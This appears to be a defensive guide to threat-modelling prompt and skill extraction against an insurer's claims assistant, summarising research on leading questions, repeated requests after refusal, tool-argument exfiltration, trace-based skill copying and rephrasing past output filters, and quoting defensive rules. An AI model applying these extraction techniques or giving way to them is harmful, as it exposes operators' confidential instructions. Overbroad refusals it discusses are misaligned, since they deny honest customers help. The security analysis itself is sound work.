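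Agents keep much of their hidden context in files that such a tool could open. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), these files include skills, memory and sub-agent definitions, and some agents also read changes to the system prompt from a configuration file. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found the agent's main configuration in one file, its persona and operating limits in several others, and evidence of its available tools in a session record. That record doesn't preserve the full tool descriptions, so a customer who opened it would learn less than from the context itself. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes files more sensitive than prompts, including database passwords and access keys in working folders and a log that records every tool call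 with its arguments.

A tool's purpose is a poor guide to its authority. In one scenario from *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an agent has six tools that can all make the same change for a personnel department. Three use the normal workflow, with its validation and audit log. The other three do things like write directly to the employee database or use master credentials. A reviewer who considered only each tool's purpose would rate all six the same.

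The insurer can look for these tools as follows.

1. List every tool that the server runs for an ordinary account, including scripts inside skills and any further tools that those scripts call.
2. Find out whose permissions each tool uses. With the customer's own permissions, it can return only what she could already open. With the service's permissions, it may return anything the service can read.
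3. Find the broadest argument that the code accepts, such as any path, web address or search query. A restriction in the description doesn't count. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of a tool that returns credentials and whose description demands the user's explicit permission, a rule that an attacker can try to make the agent ignore.
4. Call the tool directly from a customer's account, without the model, and try to reach the prompt, the skills, the logs and another customer's file. Leaving out the model matters because it might politely decline during the test and comply a week later.
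5. Narrow the tool, or classify it as privileged and take it away from ordinary accounts.

These are some common cases to try in the fourth step.

| Tool | Intended use | Effect to test for |
|---|---|---|
| File reader | Read an attached invoice | Opens skills or configuration files |
| Document search | Find the terms of a policy | Searches an index that also holds staff manuals |
| Web page reader | Check a repairer's website | Opens pages on the company's internal network |
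| Code runner | Add up an estimate | Lists the files and settings of the machine it runs on |
| Conversation export | Send the customer a transcript | Includes system messages and raw tool results |

*Takedown* (2025) describes how attackers can abuse coding agents' file tools to read or write arbitrary files. The insurer could make `read_document` take an attachment number instead of a path, and have the server check that the attachment belongs to the customer's claim. Blocking the skills folder might break the assistant, because some agents load their own skills through the same file reader. Those agents need a separate way to load them.

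If the insurer leaves the tool as it is, its customers are no longer ordinary users under the threat model, because they can read configuration. Test results would also be confusing, because a model that never disclosed anything in conversation could still fail because of a file path, and better refusals wouldn't fix that.

### What the attacker knows

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows everything the insurer and its suppliers have published, including the provider's documentation, which shows how tool definitions reach the model. She can also study how other companies write their prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* points to public collections of leaked prompts from more than 30 AI products, along with details of their tools.

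If the attacker knows which model the assistant uses, she can rent the same one, give it an invented claims prompt and practise without using up any of her messages at the insurer. How much this helps is uncertain. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested PLeak, an attack that tunes its request on a local model and then sends it to the target. They tuned it on Llama 2, an old open model, and used it against newer ones. The similarity between the extracted and reference prompts stayed below 0.25, while a plain request scored between 0.55 and 0.67. Practice on the wrong model was apparently worse than none, but this doesn't show how well practice on the right one would work. The insurer should still assume the attacker knows which model it uses, because it can't expect to keep a supplier's name secret for long.

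The threat model should also assume the attacker knows the defence's design, but not values the insurer can easily replace, such as a random string planted in the prompt. Former employees know the design, and vendors advertise their filters. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs gave similar advice about ciphers in 1883.

An operator can also test weaker attackers. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which concerns injection, uses a scale that runs from a naive attacker to a fully compromised model that obeys every malicious instruction. Testing along such a scale shows where a defence begins to fail. But the insurer should base its public claim on results against the attacker who knows the design, because the insurer can't choose which kind of customer it gets.

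### An attacker who can add tools

Xie and colleagues study an attacker with the most access that still counts as ordinary. They cover six coding agents, assistants that write and run software: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The attacker has no administrative rights and can't change the model or the built-in tools. But she runs the product on her own computer and can register her own tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents.

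That extra power gives her a different way to extract text, because she writes her tool's definition and so decides which arguments the model must supply. Xie and colleagues found that models which refused to disclose their instructions in conversation would often copy them into an argument of the attacker's tool. She could then read the argument in the product's preview of the call or on her own server. The recovered text included role descriptions, the descriptions and arguments of built-in tools, safety policies and rules of behaviour. Since every copy of a release has the same instructions, what she learned from her own copy also applied to other people's.

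The researchers first gave leaked prompts from a public collection to several models and tried to extract the prompts. Their method reached similarities between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the agent, and no other method exceeded 0.70. They then attacked the real products in 25 combinations of agent and model, all with models from 2025. Their method recovered the most text in 18 combinations. In two others, older attacks made by typing a request into the chat recovered more. No method recovered anything in the remaining five, four of which used GPT-5.

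The scores on the real products are relative because Xie and colleagues did not have the true prompts. They divided the number of sentences that a method recovered by the number recovered by all methods combined. A method could therefore get a perfect score and still miss half of the prompt. They also kept only the best of ten trials for each method, so the scores apply to an attacker who tries repeatedly.

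The insurer's customers can't register tools, so a security claim about them needn't cover this attack. But part of the attack could still work. When the assistant opens an insurance claim, it writes a description of the loss into the claim file, which the customer can read on the insurer's website. Text the model writes as an argument to an ordinary tool can therefore reach the customer without passing through the chat. The insurer should count this text as output and apply its filter to it too.

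### The query budget

A query budget should set limits per conversation, per account and over a longer period such as a month. The insurer has to decide what counts as a query. If the chat window has a button to regenerate an answer, every click gives the customer another try. Long messages can contain many questions, so a limit on the number of messages needs a limit on their length too.

The budget matters because small risks add up. Suppose each attempt makes the assistant disclose the approval amount with probability p, independently of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

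P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.02, the chance grows as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

A filter that stops 98% of attempts would probably fail against a customer who spends an afternoon trying to get past it. To keep the risk of disclosure at 5% over 100 attempts, the insurer would need the chance of disclosure per attempt to be about 0.0005, or one in roughly 1,950.

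The formula requires an estimate of p, which many published results don't provide. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, an AI agent steered by a researcher extracted a random 16-character secret from 296 of 363 models. A model counted as soon as it disclosed the secret once, so the result doesn't distinguish a model that leaks on every request from one that leaks on every thousandth. As in this study, an attacker with ordinary chat access may have software writing her messages, so the query budget shouldn't depend on how fast a person types.

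Attempts often aren't independent. If the service always gives the same answer to the same message, a hundred identical messages amount to one attempt. The chance of success can also differ between customers. Suppose the insurer runs two versions of the model, one that leaks in 4% of attempts and one that never leaks, and permanently assigns half its customers to each. The average leak rate per attempt is still 2%, but half the customers can never succeed, so the average chance of success after 100 attempts is 49% instead of 87%.

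Learning pushes the chance up. The adaptive attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* remembers which variants the defence blocked, and her strength grows with each attempt. If a customer succeeds with probability 2% in each of her first 50 attempts and 4% in each of the next 50, her overall chance is about 95%. A version of the formula that covers this case is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

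where each pᵢ is the chance of success on attempt i, given that all earlier ones failed. It remains correct when attempts affect one another, but the insurer then has to measure how p changes over a long attack.

Suspending accounts reduces n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the insurer suspends a customer after ten failed attempts and she can't return with another account, the original 2% chance per attempt gives her an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A query budget limits attackers only if the gateway enforces it. Otherwise, it only describes how many attempts the testers made.

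### Three levels of observation

The same question can reveal more or less depending on how much of the assistant's work the customer sees. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, define three levels for a customer who tries to copy a hidden skill S by submitting a task x:

Output: o₃(x) = (d, y_S(x))

Trace: o₂(x) = (d, tr_S(x), y_S(x))

Differential: o₁(x) = (d, M, Π, T, tr_S(x), y_S(x), tr_∅(x), y_∅(x))

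Here d is the skill's public name and description, and y is the final answer with any returned files. The trace, tr, lists the tool calls with their arguments and results. M is the model, Π is the software and instructions that direct it, and T is its set of tools. The subscript ∅ marks a run of the same task without the skill. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the customer sees | Deployment that Tsai and colleagues give as an example |
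|---|---|---|
| Output | The finished result | Automated medical coding, or customer support billed per resolved case |
| Trace | The result and the tool activity behind it | An agent or monitoring system that shows its tool calls so that customers can audit the work |
| Differential | Both of these, plus a matched run without the skill | A public model and public agent software, with only the skill held in a sealed computing environment |

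The insurer's chat window shows final answers, so it appears to belong at the Output level. Staff should still inspect the data that reaches the browser, because some web pages receive tool calls without displaying them. If the claims tool returned the approval amount with each decision, anyone who could read the trace would see it, even if the assistant never mentioned it.

The differential level applies to a service whose only secret is the skill. The attacker already knows the system instructions, which are part of Π, so the service cannot meaningfully claim to protect its system prompt at this level.

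Traces seem to account for most of the difference between the levels. With the same tasks and target model, Daydreaming's attack recovered 72% of the skill's benefit at Output, 87% at Trace and 86% at Differential, measured by the checks an agent passed during its work. The last two figures are too close to rank.

### SigLeak and the reading of traces

*Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He et al., 2026) presents SigLeak, an attack that uses traces to look for habits a skill produces, without asking for the skill itself. In one spreadsheet task, an agent with Anthropic's skill wrote formulas and tried to recalculate them. An agent with another skill computed the values first and entered them as plain numbers, and an agent without a skill reasoned directly to wrong values. An observer could tell the three apart without reading any instructions.

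SigLeak starts from a short public description of the task. It writes six varied jobs that force the agent to make many decisions, and submits each one twice, the second time telling the agent not to use its skills. A language model compares the two traces and drafts a skill from the recurring differences. SigLeak then runs up to two more rounds of three jobs to find behaviour that the draft doesn't cover. The attack takes at most 12 pairs of runs, so it fits a small query budget.

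The researchers tested the copied skills on five kinds of task. The table gives the average gain in success rate over an agent with no skill.

| What the agent received | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true skill | 9.0 |
| SigLeak's copy | 6.9 |
| A summary of traces from runs with the skill only | 3.7 |
| A skill guessed from the task description | 3.3 |
| The result of asking for the skill directly, with a defensive instruction in place | 0.0 |

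SigLeak's copy provided about three-quarters of the true skill's benefit, but someone could get nearly half of the copy's gain by guessing, without ever using the service. In tests on one model, the copies contained on average only about 20% of the true skills' rules, compared with 13.5% for guesses. Still, the attack did recover some information specific to its target. When three skills for searching scientific papers were attacked from the same description, each copy most closely resembled its own original.

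Geng and colleagues ran all of this on their own machines and did not probe any commercial service. The result depends on the agent obeying an instruction not to use its skills, and a commercial service could refuse that instruction. An operator that shows traces and honours such requests gives its customers something close to the Differential level, perhaps without realising it. The insurer should control from its server when a skill applies, and ignore customers' instructions about skill use.

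### Probabilities, reasoning and refusals

Some services reveal more than the text of the answer. A programming interface may return token probabilities, which show how likely each fragment of the answer was under the model and sometimes how likely the alternatives were. Other services display the model's reasoning before the answer, and this reasoning may mention a rule that the model then refuses to state.

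Refusal messages can leak information, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the insurer's output filter replaces a blocked answer with "I can't share that", while the model itself declines in longer and friendlier sentences. A customer who sees the short message knows that the model had produced something protected. She can then use the filter as an oracle, a reliable yes-or-no check on her guesses. Using the same message for every refusal removes this signal. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* also reports behaviour in one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that could allow an oracle strategy.

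Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to put all these channels on one scale. They write Z for everything visible in one reply, T for the fact that the attacker wants to learn, and I(Z;T) for the mutual information between them. This measures in bits how much a reply reduces her uncertainty about T. A perfectly reliable yes or no that halves the possibilities gives one bit. If ε is the failure rate she accepts, they claim that she needs at least

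N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. Doubling the leak would halve the number of queries, while much greater certainty would cost only a few more.

The formula can't give a universal minimum. Suppose the customer wants to know whether an approval limit exists, both answers are equally likely, and one reply settles it. That reply carries one bit and leaves no error, yet for ε = 0.01 the formula gives a minimum of seven queries. The proof uses an upper bound on a term where it needs a lower bound. The formula is a reasonable guide to scaling when every reply provides only noisy evidence, but the insurer shouldn't use it to set a safe message limit.

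Another bound in the same paper is more useful for hidden text. If the secret is one of K equally likely values, then

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I(Z;T)

Suppose the approval amount could be any of 1,000 round figures and the customer accepts a 10% chance of error. She then needs to learn about 8 bits. If the refusal message is a perfect oracle, revealing one bit per question, she needs at least eight questions. If each reply leaks a tenth of a bit, she needs at least 80. A monthly limit of 1,000 messages is therefore far too high to protect a single number on its own, unless the replies leak almost nothing.

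Kaneko and Baldwin also measured how many queries attacks took depending on what the attacker could see. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand. Adding logits, the raw scores behind token probabilities, reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These rounded figures combine prompt extraction with two other kinds of attack. For prompts, success meant a ROUGE-L score of at least 80%, so a single leaked fact wouldn't count. The experiments stopped at 2,000 queries. One of the two adaptive methods normally uses the model's internal gradients, which ordinary customers can't compute. The order of these three results is more likely to apply to the claims assistant than the numbers are.

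In their tests, lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, also reduced leakage and increased the number of queries an attack needed. Attackers who adapted to the replies benefited from each additional signal, but those who only reworded a fixed request gained little. An insurer that tests with a fixed list of requests could therefore wrongly conclude that showing the reasoning is harmless.

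### The access paragraph for the claims assistant

The insurer hides reasoning and tool activity, uses one refusal message and limits messages at the gateway to 25 per conversation, 100 a day and 1,000 in any 30 days. The limits are this high because a customer with a complicated claim may need many messages in one week. The monthly limit still requires the defence to fail very rarely. If each message had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing the approval amount, a customer who used her full monthly allowance would have about a 63% chance of learning it. The threat model can then describe her access as follows.

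> The attacker is a customer with one account, tied to one policy, on the only plan the insurer offers. She can write any message, automate her messages and alter her browser's requests. The server will run four tools for her, which find her policy, open a claim, attach a document and report a claim's status. The insurer has tested the tools and found that none can read the assistant's configuration, skills or logs, or another customer's records. She can't register tools or switch skills on or off. She knows the public documentation, the model and the design of the defence, but not the protected text or the current values of planted strings. She may send 25 messages per conversation, 100 per day and 1,000 in any 30 days, and each regenerated answer counts as a message. She may adapt every message to earlier replies. She sees final answers, a uniform refusal message and any text the assistant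 writes into her claim file. She doesn't see tool calls, raw tool results, token probabilities, the model's reasoning or a matched run without the hidden context.

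## Leading questions

A leading question suggests or assumes part of the hidden text and asks the model to confirm, correct or complete it. The customer can ask such questions because, under the access paragraph, they can write any message. A model that refuses a request to show its instructions may still answer a leading question about them.

One reason leading questions work is that the assistant is there partly to correct customers, who often misstate the insurer's rules. If a customer believes she has to post her photographs to head office, it should tell her that she can attach them in the chat. Correcting a wrong statement about the hidden approval rule looks like the same task. *Just Ask* attributes such failures to a conflict between helpfulness and safety constraints, and to training that taught the model to refuse some kinds of request but not unfamiliar versions of them.

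The other reason is that an assistant can't honestly deny a rule that the customer has stated correctly. It can decline to answer, but models differ in how they do this. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on five direct requests, repeating each with four different secret numbers, for 160 queries in total. Four of the five requests assumed that the secret existed. No model disclosed the number, but some denied having a secret, while others acknowledged that they had confidential instructions.

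### The forms of leading question

| Form | What the customer does | Why a model may go along |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Asks about a detail of a rule as if everyone knew the rule existed | The answer seems to disclose only the detail |
| Proposed wording | Offers a version of the rule, perhaps deliberately wrong or unfinished | Correcting and completing text are everyday tasks |
| Claimed authority or purpose | Says she is an auditor, a developer or a researcher | The model can't check, and some people have good reasons to ask |
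| Small request, then larger ones | Starts with what the assistant does and moves towards how it decides | Each question is close to one the model has already answered |
| Pressure after a refusal | Insists, or claims that the model overlooked an instruction | Models tend to give way when users challenge them |

The insurer's auditors and developers have their own access, so the customer chat never needs to accept a user's claim to be one of them. Questions that propose wording for confirmation are much harder to exclude, because honest customers ask them to check their understanding.

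### What each reply reveals

Suppose a customer says she has heard that only the insurer's staff can change a claim decision, and asks whether that is right. The insurer has already accepted disclosure of this rule, so answering her is harmless. A yes or no would matter more if she were guessing the approval amount.

| Reply | Guess about the staff rule | Guess about the approval amount |
|---|---|---|
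| Yes | Confirms something the claims department would tell her by phone | Confirms the protected figure |
| No | Rules out one version, and a correction may supply the true one | Rules out one figure, and a correction may supply the true one |
| Refusal | Suggests that the subject is sensitive | Confirms the figure if the model refuses only correct guesses |

How much she learns depends on how the model treats wrong guesses. Let p be the probability she gives her guess beforehand, a the rate at which the model gives a certain reply to correct guesses, and b the rate at which it gives the same reply to wrong ones. After that reply, the probability that her guess is correct is

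P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The figures below are invented, and the customer starts at 50%.

| Reply | Rate for correct guesses | Rate for wrong guesses | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from a careful model | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Yes, from a model that agrees with most statements | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Refusal, mostly of correct guesses | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Refusal, regardless of the guess | 90% | 90% | 50% |

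A yes to a leading question is weak evidence of a leak if the model also agrees with false statements. A tester who asks only about the true approval amount could therefore report a leak when the model would have said yes to a wrong amount too. Asking about wrong amounts as well would reveal this.

### How productive confirmation is

The clearest measurement comes from a different setting, groups of AI agents that pass work to one another, which Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. In each scenario, they tracked one protected value, such as a diagnosis or an account number, through conversations made up of eight scripted types of turn. In a confirmation probe, one agent asks another to confirm, deny or restate a specific candidate value.

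| Type of turn | Turns | Disclosures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation probe | 2,212 | 574 | 25.9% |
| Rapport, the next most productive type | 2,916 | 78 | 2.7% |
| All seven other types together | 25,543 | 422 | 1.7% |

Of the 2,212 confirmation turns, 25.9% disclosed the value. (The paper's text refers to the 2,212 as "disclosing turns", but in its table 2,212 is the total number of confirmation turns.) By the table's counts, confirmation probes made up 8% of all turns and 58% of disclosures.

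An insurer can't treat this one-in-four rate as the chance that a customer's guess will succeed, because the agents were cooperating on a task and the values were personal and business data rather than hidden instructions. An agent may also just repeat a correct value that the probe named, and the table doesn't separate these echoes from new disclosures. The large gap between confirmation and other turns is still a good reason to test leading questions.

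Many extraction tests can't detect this weakness because they use a secret that nobody could guess. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, the system prompt told each model not to confirm or deny guesses, but most of them still disclosed the secret. However, the secret was random and only the exact string counted as a capture, so the result doesn't show how the same models would respond to someone who guessed £750.

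### Whether a pretext helps

*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared claimed roles and purposes with a plain request. Its 120 prompts combined ten basic requests for a complete skill with four scenarios (an educational purpose, a hypothetical situation, an authorised role or none) and three prompt structures (worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or none).

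The target was a popular public skill that helps agents find other skills. The researchers installed it in OpenCode, a coding agent, and ran the prompts on five models. They sent each prompt up to three times and scored the most revealing response. A separate model estimated the leakage ratio, which runs from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (nearly everything disclosed). These are the averages for prompts without an added structure.

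| Scenario | Responses containing the whole skill word for word | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.91 |
| Educational | 68% | 0.85 |
| Hypothetical | 64% | 0.87 |
| Authorised role | 58% | 0.81 |

All three pretexts produced more complete copies than the plain request, but a lower average leakage ratio. The pretexts may have made some models comply fully and others more likely to resist. On Claude Haiku 4.5, claiming a role reduced the ratio from 0.95 to 0.42. Each average covers only 50 scored responses, so the difference between 48% and 58% is five responses. The models had no added instruction to keep the skill secret in this test, so the high rates are for an undefended skill.

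Plain requests also did well in *Just Ask*. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent limited to plain requests reached a similarity of 0.801 within three attempts, while an agent that chose among many strategies reached 0.756. After ten attempts, the first agent was still at 0.801, but the second had reached 0.889. The insurer should therefore assume that an attacker may use any pretext, but it could miss the simplest attack if it tests only elaborate stories.

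### Choosing the next question

The strategic agent, JustAsk, has 14 methods that take a single message and 14 that unfold over several. They cover every form in the table above. It chooses the method s with the highest value of

r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the method's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The first term favours methods that have worked, and the second favours methods the agent has rarely tried. An attacker of this kind doesn't need to know in advance which question suits the insurer's model.

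With up to 15 attempts on each of five production assistants, JustAsk reached an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.606 for the best of three fixed methods. The most reliable scores are for Gemini CLI (0.872) and Codex CLI (0.671), because their source code contains their prompts. Like the scores in the ExtraHerO study, these measure similarity, not the share of the prompt recovered.

The same work also reports success on all 41 models it tested through an API, but success in those tests meant only that descriptions from separate attempts agreed. Only 2% of the extracted prompts were verbatim, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless, which a model could produce without an operator's prompt.

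The number of messages is more useful for a threat model. Single-message methods were enough in 86% of the successes, but models available only through an API took 4.8 turns on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the most resistant, took 11 turns in one run. In another, after a single question had failed, the attacker offered help and claimed a role before making the request in the second message.

### Insisting after a refusal

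Researchers have known since 2024 that a second message can make extraction much more likely to succeed. That year, *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The first message combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text. The second repeated the request, claiming that the model had overlooked it. The average success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second, and the rate for GPT-4 rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

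A smaller experiment separated the effects of the challenge and the repetition.

| First message | Second message | Average success after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Challenge only | 21% |
| Ordinary question | Challenge and request | 58% |
| Question and request | Request again | 47% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request again | 87% |

When both messages contained the request, adding the challenge raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. The printed averages differ from the averages of the ten models' results by up to four points, too little to affect this result. Leaks of retrieved documents counted as successes, as did leaks of instructions. For the closed models, the share of responses that leaked instructions rose from about 10% to 79%.

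These rates are dated, since the models are at least two years old, and the main test added no defences. Combining all the prompt-level and input defences cut average attack success on the closed models to 5.3%. Still, the finding shows that the insurer's testers can't stop at the first refusal, because they would then measure only the equivalent of the 17.7% rate.

### How far defensive instructions help

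Instructing a model not to reveal its prompt can reduce disclosure, and a more detailed instruction helps more on average. *Just Ask* tested four models with no defence, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a longer instruction that also described known attack methods. The simple instruction reduced average similarity by 6.0%, from 0.719 to 0.676, and the longer one reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.587. On Claude Opus 4.5, however, similarity was slightly higher with the simple instruction than with no defence.

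Wang and colleagues tested three defensive texts placed inside the skill. The figures here are for the plain request.

| Defence | Whole skill word for word | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0.91 |
| Short instruction at the start | 18% | 0.76 |
| Instructions at the start and end | 22% | 0.75 |
| SkillGuard-5, a structured set of rules | 0% | 0.67 |

SkillGuard-5 reduced complete copies to zero for all 12 combinations of scenario and structure, but the average leakage ratio remained between 0.30 and 0.71. A response that omits one line of the skill doesn't count as a complete copy, so a response can leak most of the skill without being counted. On Kimi K2.5, plain requests with worked examples still produced an average ROUGE-L of 98.75, so the model was reproducing almost all of the text.

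The same researchers put a detector in front of the agent. It blocked all 120 attack prompts and none of 120 harmless ones. But its instructions listed research, classes and audits as possible pretexts, which closely matches the scenarios in the test. Every attack prompt also asked for the complete skill, so the detector's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle a customer who offers one sentence and asks whether it is accurate.

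Their output filter reduced the leakage ratio for plain requests from 0.91 to 0.05. It did this by removing any response whose ratio reached 0.60, so the measure was bound to fall. A filter that compares answers with the protected text also has nothing to match when the answer is "Yes, that's right." (Filters and reworded answers are a subject of their own.)

### What the threat model should state

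The insurer can add a second paragraph after the one on access.

> The attacker may presuppose, guess or deliberately misstate hidden content. She may claim any role or purpose, build up from small requests, and repeat a refused request any number of times. She may use all 25 messages of a conversation and continue in new conversations within the daily and monthly limits. It counts as a leak if the assistant confirms a correct guess of the approval amount or of a parameter of `override_claim`, or if its refusals let her tell a correct guess from wrong ones. Confirming text that the insurer has agreed to disclose does not count.

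Twenty-five messages are enough for the 11-turn sequence that GPT-5.2-Codex required. The paragraph also prevents the insurer from basing its claim on a filter that scores each message separately, an approach that Nayan and colleagues found effective against naive single-turn attempts but limited against attackers who adapt over several turns.

The judge of the test needs to see the question as well as the answer, because "yes" contains no protected text. The judge model in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* receives the system instruction, the user's message and the response. Its rule that anything enabling reconstruction is a leak would be too broad for the insurer, since denying even one wrong amount rules out a possibility. A single denial can pass the test, though many denials together raise the problem of combining answers.

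### Uniform refusals and honest customers

Refusing every leading question in the same words protects the hidden information only if the decision to refuse doesn't depend on whether the guess is right. An assistant that says no to £500 and £600 but gives the standard refusal to £750 has revealed the amount.

The most reliable way to prevent this is to have a component without access to the amount decide whether to refuse, based only on the question's subject, so that it can't treat correct guesses differently. If a question gets past it, though, the model behind it still has access to the amount. Denying every guess would also hide the amount, but the assistant would then lie to any customer who guessed correctly.

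Uniform refusals can easily become too broad. Wang and colleagues print one defensive text that classes confirming a guessed rule as disclosure and requires the model to reply with a single fixed sentence. The model must also treat doubtful cases as attacks and offer no alternative. At the insurer, a customer who asks how the assistant handles water damage could receive only that sentence. The sentence also names the skill file, which confirms that a skill exists.

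A test with no false alarms does not prove that wrongful refusals are rare. The detector raised none in 120 harmless prompts, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. If 2,000 customers a day asked what the assistant could do, up to 50 might be refused. The rate could be higher, because the study's harmless prompts were written to be clearly harmless, while real customers ask questions that may be easier to mistake for extraction attempts, such as why a claim was rejected or what the assistant checks.

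The insurer should therefore limit uniform refusals to questions about the approval amount, the staff tools and the text of the skill. It can publish a description of the assistant's functions and let the assistant answer from it freely. The assistant can also admit that it has confidential instructions, since the threat model already assumes the attacker knows this. When it refuses to discuss an approval limit, it can still tell the customer what will happen next with her claim.

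## Rephrasing to evade filters

A filter is a program, separate from the assistant's model, that checks text and blocks whatever fails its test. A request filter checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the customer. Rephrasing gets past these filters by changing a text's wording or form while keeping its meaning. The customer can reword her own message and can also ask the model to reword its answer.

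### What each filter compares

| Filter | What it compares | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules on the request | The message with a list of words and patterns | The message | Synonyms, misspellings, other languages |
| Trained classifier on the request | The message with patterns learned from earlier attacks | The message, and labelled examples for training | Requests unlike its training examples |
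| Exact match on the answer | The answer with a protected passage | The answer and the current protected text | A change of a single word |
| N-gram match on the answer | Every run of n consecutive words in the two texts | The same | New wording, translation, encoding |
| Embedding similarity on the answer | Numerical representations of the two texts' meanings | The same, and a model that computes the representations | Some translations, or one fact in a long answer |

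A request filter runs before the model answers, so it can only assess what the customer seems to be attempting. Nayan and colleagues accept this limit for AdvGuard, which can't tell whether a leak has occurred because it inspects neither the answers nor the protected prompt.

Output filters check the text that could contain the leak, but they need more access. The insurer has to give the filter a current copy of the approval rule, the staff tool definitions and the water-damage skill, and then protect that copy. The filter must also run before the customer sees the text. If the chat window displays answers word by word, a filter that looks for five-word sequences has to hold back the latest four words, and one that checks whole answers has to hold back the entire answer until it is complete.

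### One rule in three wordings

Suppose the approval rule in the insurer's prompt has twelve words: "Approve any claim below £750 automatically and send all others for review." It contains eight five-word sequences, from "Approve any claim below £750" to "send all others for review". A five-word n-gram filter blocks any answer that contains one of them.

| Answer | Shared five-word sequences | Result |
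|---|---|---|
| Approve any claim below £750 automatically and send all others for review. | 8 | Blocked |
| Approve any claim under £750 automatically and send any others for review. | 0 | Passed |
| Anything under £750 goes through without a human check, and a person reviews the rest. | 0 | Passed |

The second and third answers both disclose the whole rule. The second changes only the rule's fourth and ninth words, which leaves unbroken runs of three, four and three matching words. The third shares only "£750" and "and" with the rule, so even a filter on two-word sequences would let it through.

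One change in every five words defeats this filter. That takes two changes for the rule but about 200 for a 1,000-word skill, so the filter protects long texts better against casual rewording.

A three-word filter would catch the second answer but miss the third. It would also block many harmless answers, because a 900-word prompt contains up to 898 three-word sequences, and some will be as ordinary as "open a claim". The insurer could instead search answers for "£750". That would catch all three versions but miss "seven hundred and fifty pounds", and it would block a reply to an honest customer whose repair cost £750. It would also reveal the amount to anyone who noticed that the assistant never repeated that figure.

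### A threshold that blocks the wrong answer

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The operator chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks any answer that scores above it. The invented scores below compare four answers with the approval rule.

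| Answer | Discloses the amount? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The rule with two words changed | Yes | 0.97 |
| We settle many small claims quickly, while our staff review the larger or more complicated ones. | No | 0.85 |
| Anything under £750 goes through without a human check, and a person reviews the rest. | Yes | 0.82 |
| Please attach the invoice from your repairer. | No | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the filter blocks both the paraphrase and the second answer, a legitimate explanation of the insurer's published claims policy. At 0.90, it passes both. No threshold blocks only the paraphrase, because the harmless answer scores higher. Real scores could easily fall in this order, since similarity mostly reflects the subject of a text and the only secret here is a number.

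A narrower check would suit the approval amount better. A second language model could check whether each answer states or implies an amount below which approval is automatic. Like the component that decides on refusals, it wouldn't need the true amount. The insurer would have to write a separate check for every protected fact, which is practical for one rule but hardly for a whole skill.

### The five-word filter in 2023

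Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, appear to have been the first to test an output filter systematically against prompt extraction. They gave 11 language models prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 requests for each prompt. They counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. With no defence, the average success rate ranged from 68% to 95% across models.

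They then added a filter that returned an empty answer if the model's text shared any five-word sequence with the prompt. Average success over the three collections fell to 0% on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the requests had relied on verbatim copying. Next, they asked three models to either restructure or encode the answer in a way that an attacker could reverse afterwards.

| Model | Success with no filter | Success with the filter, altered answers |
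|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

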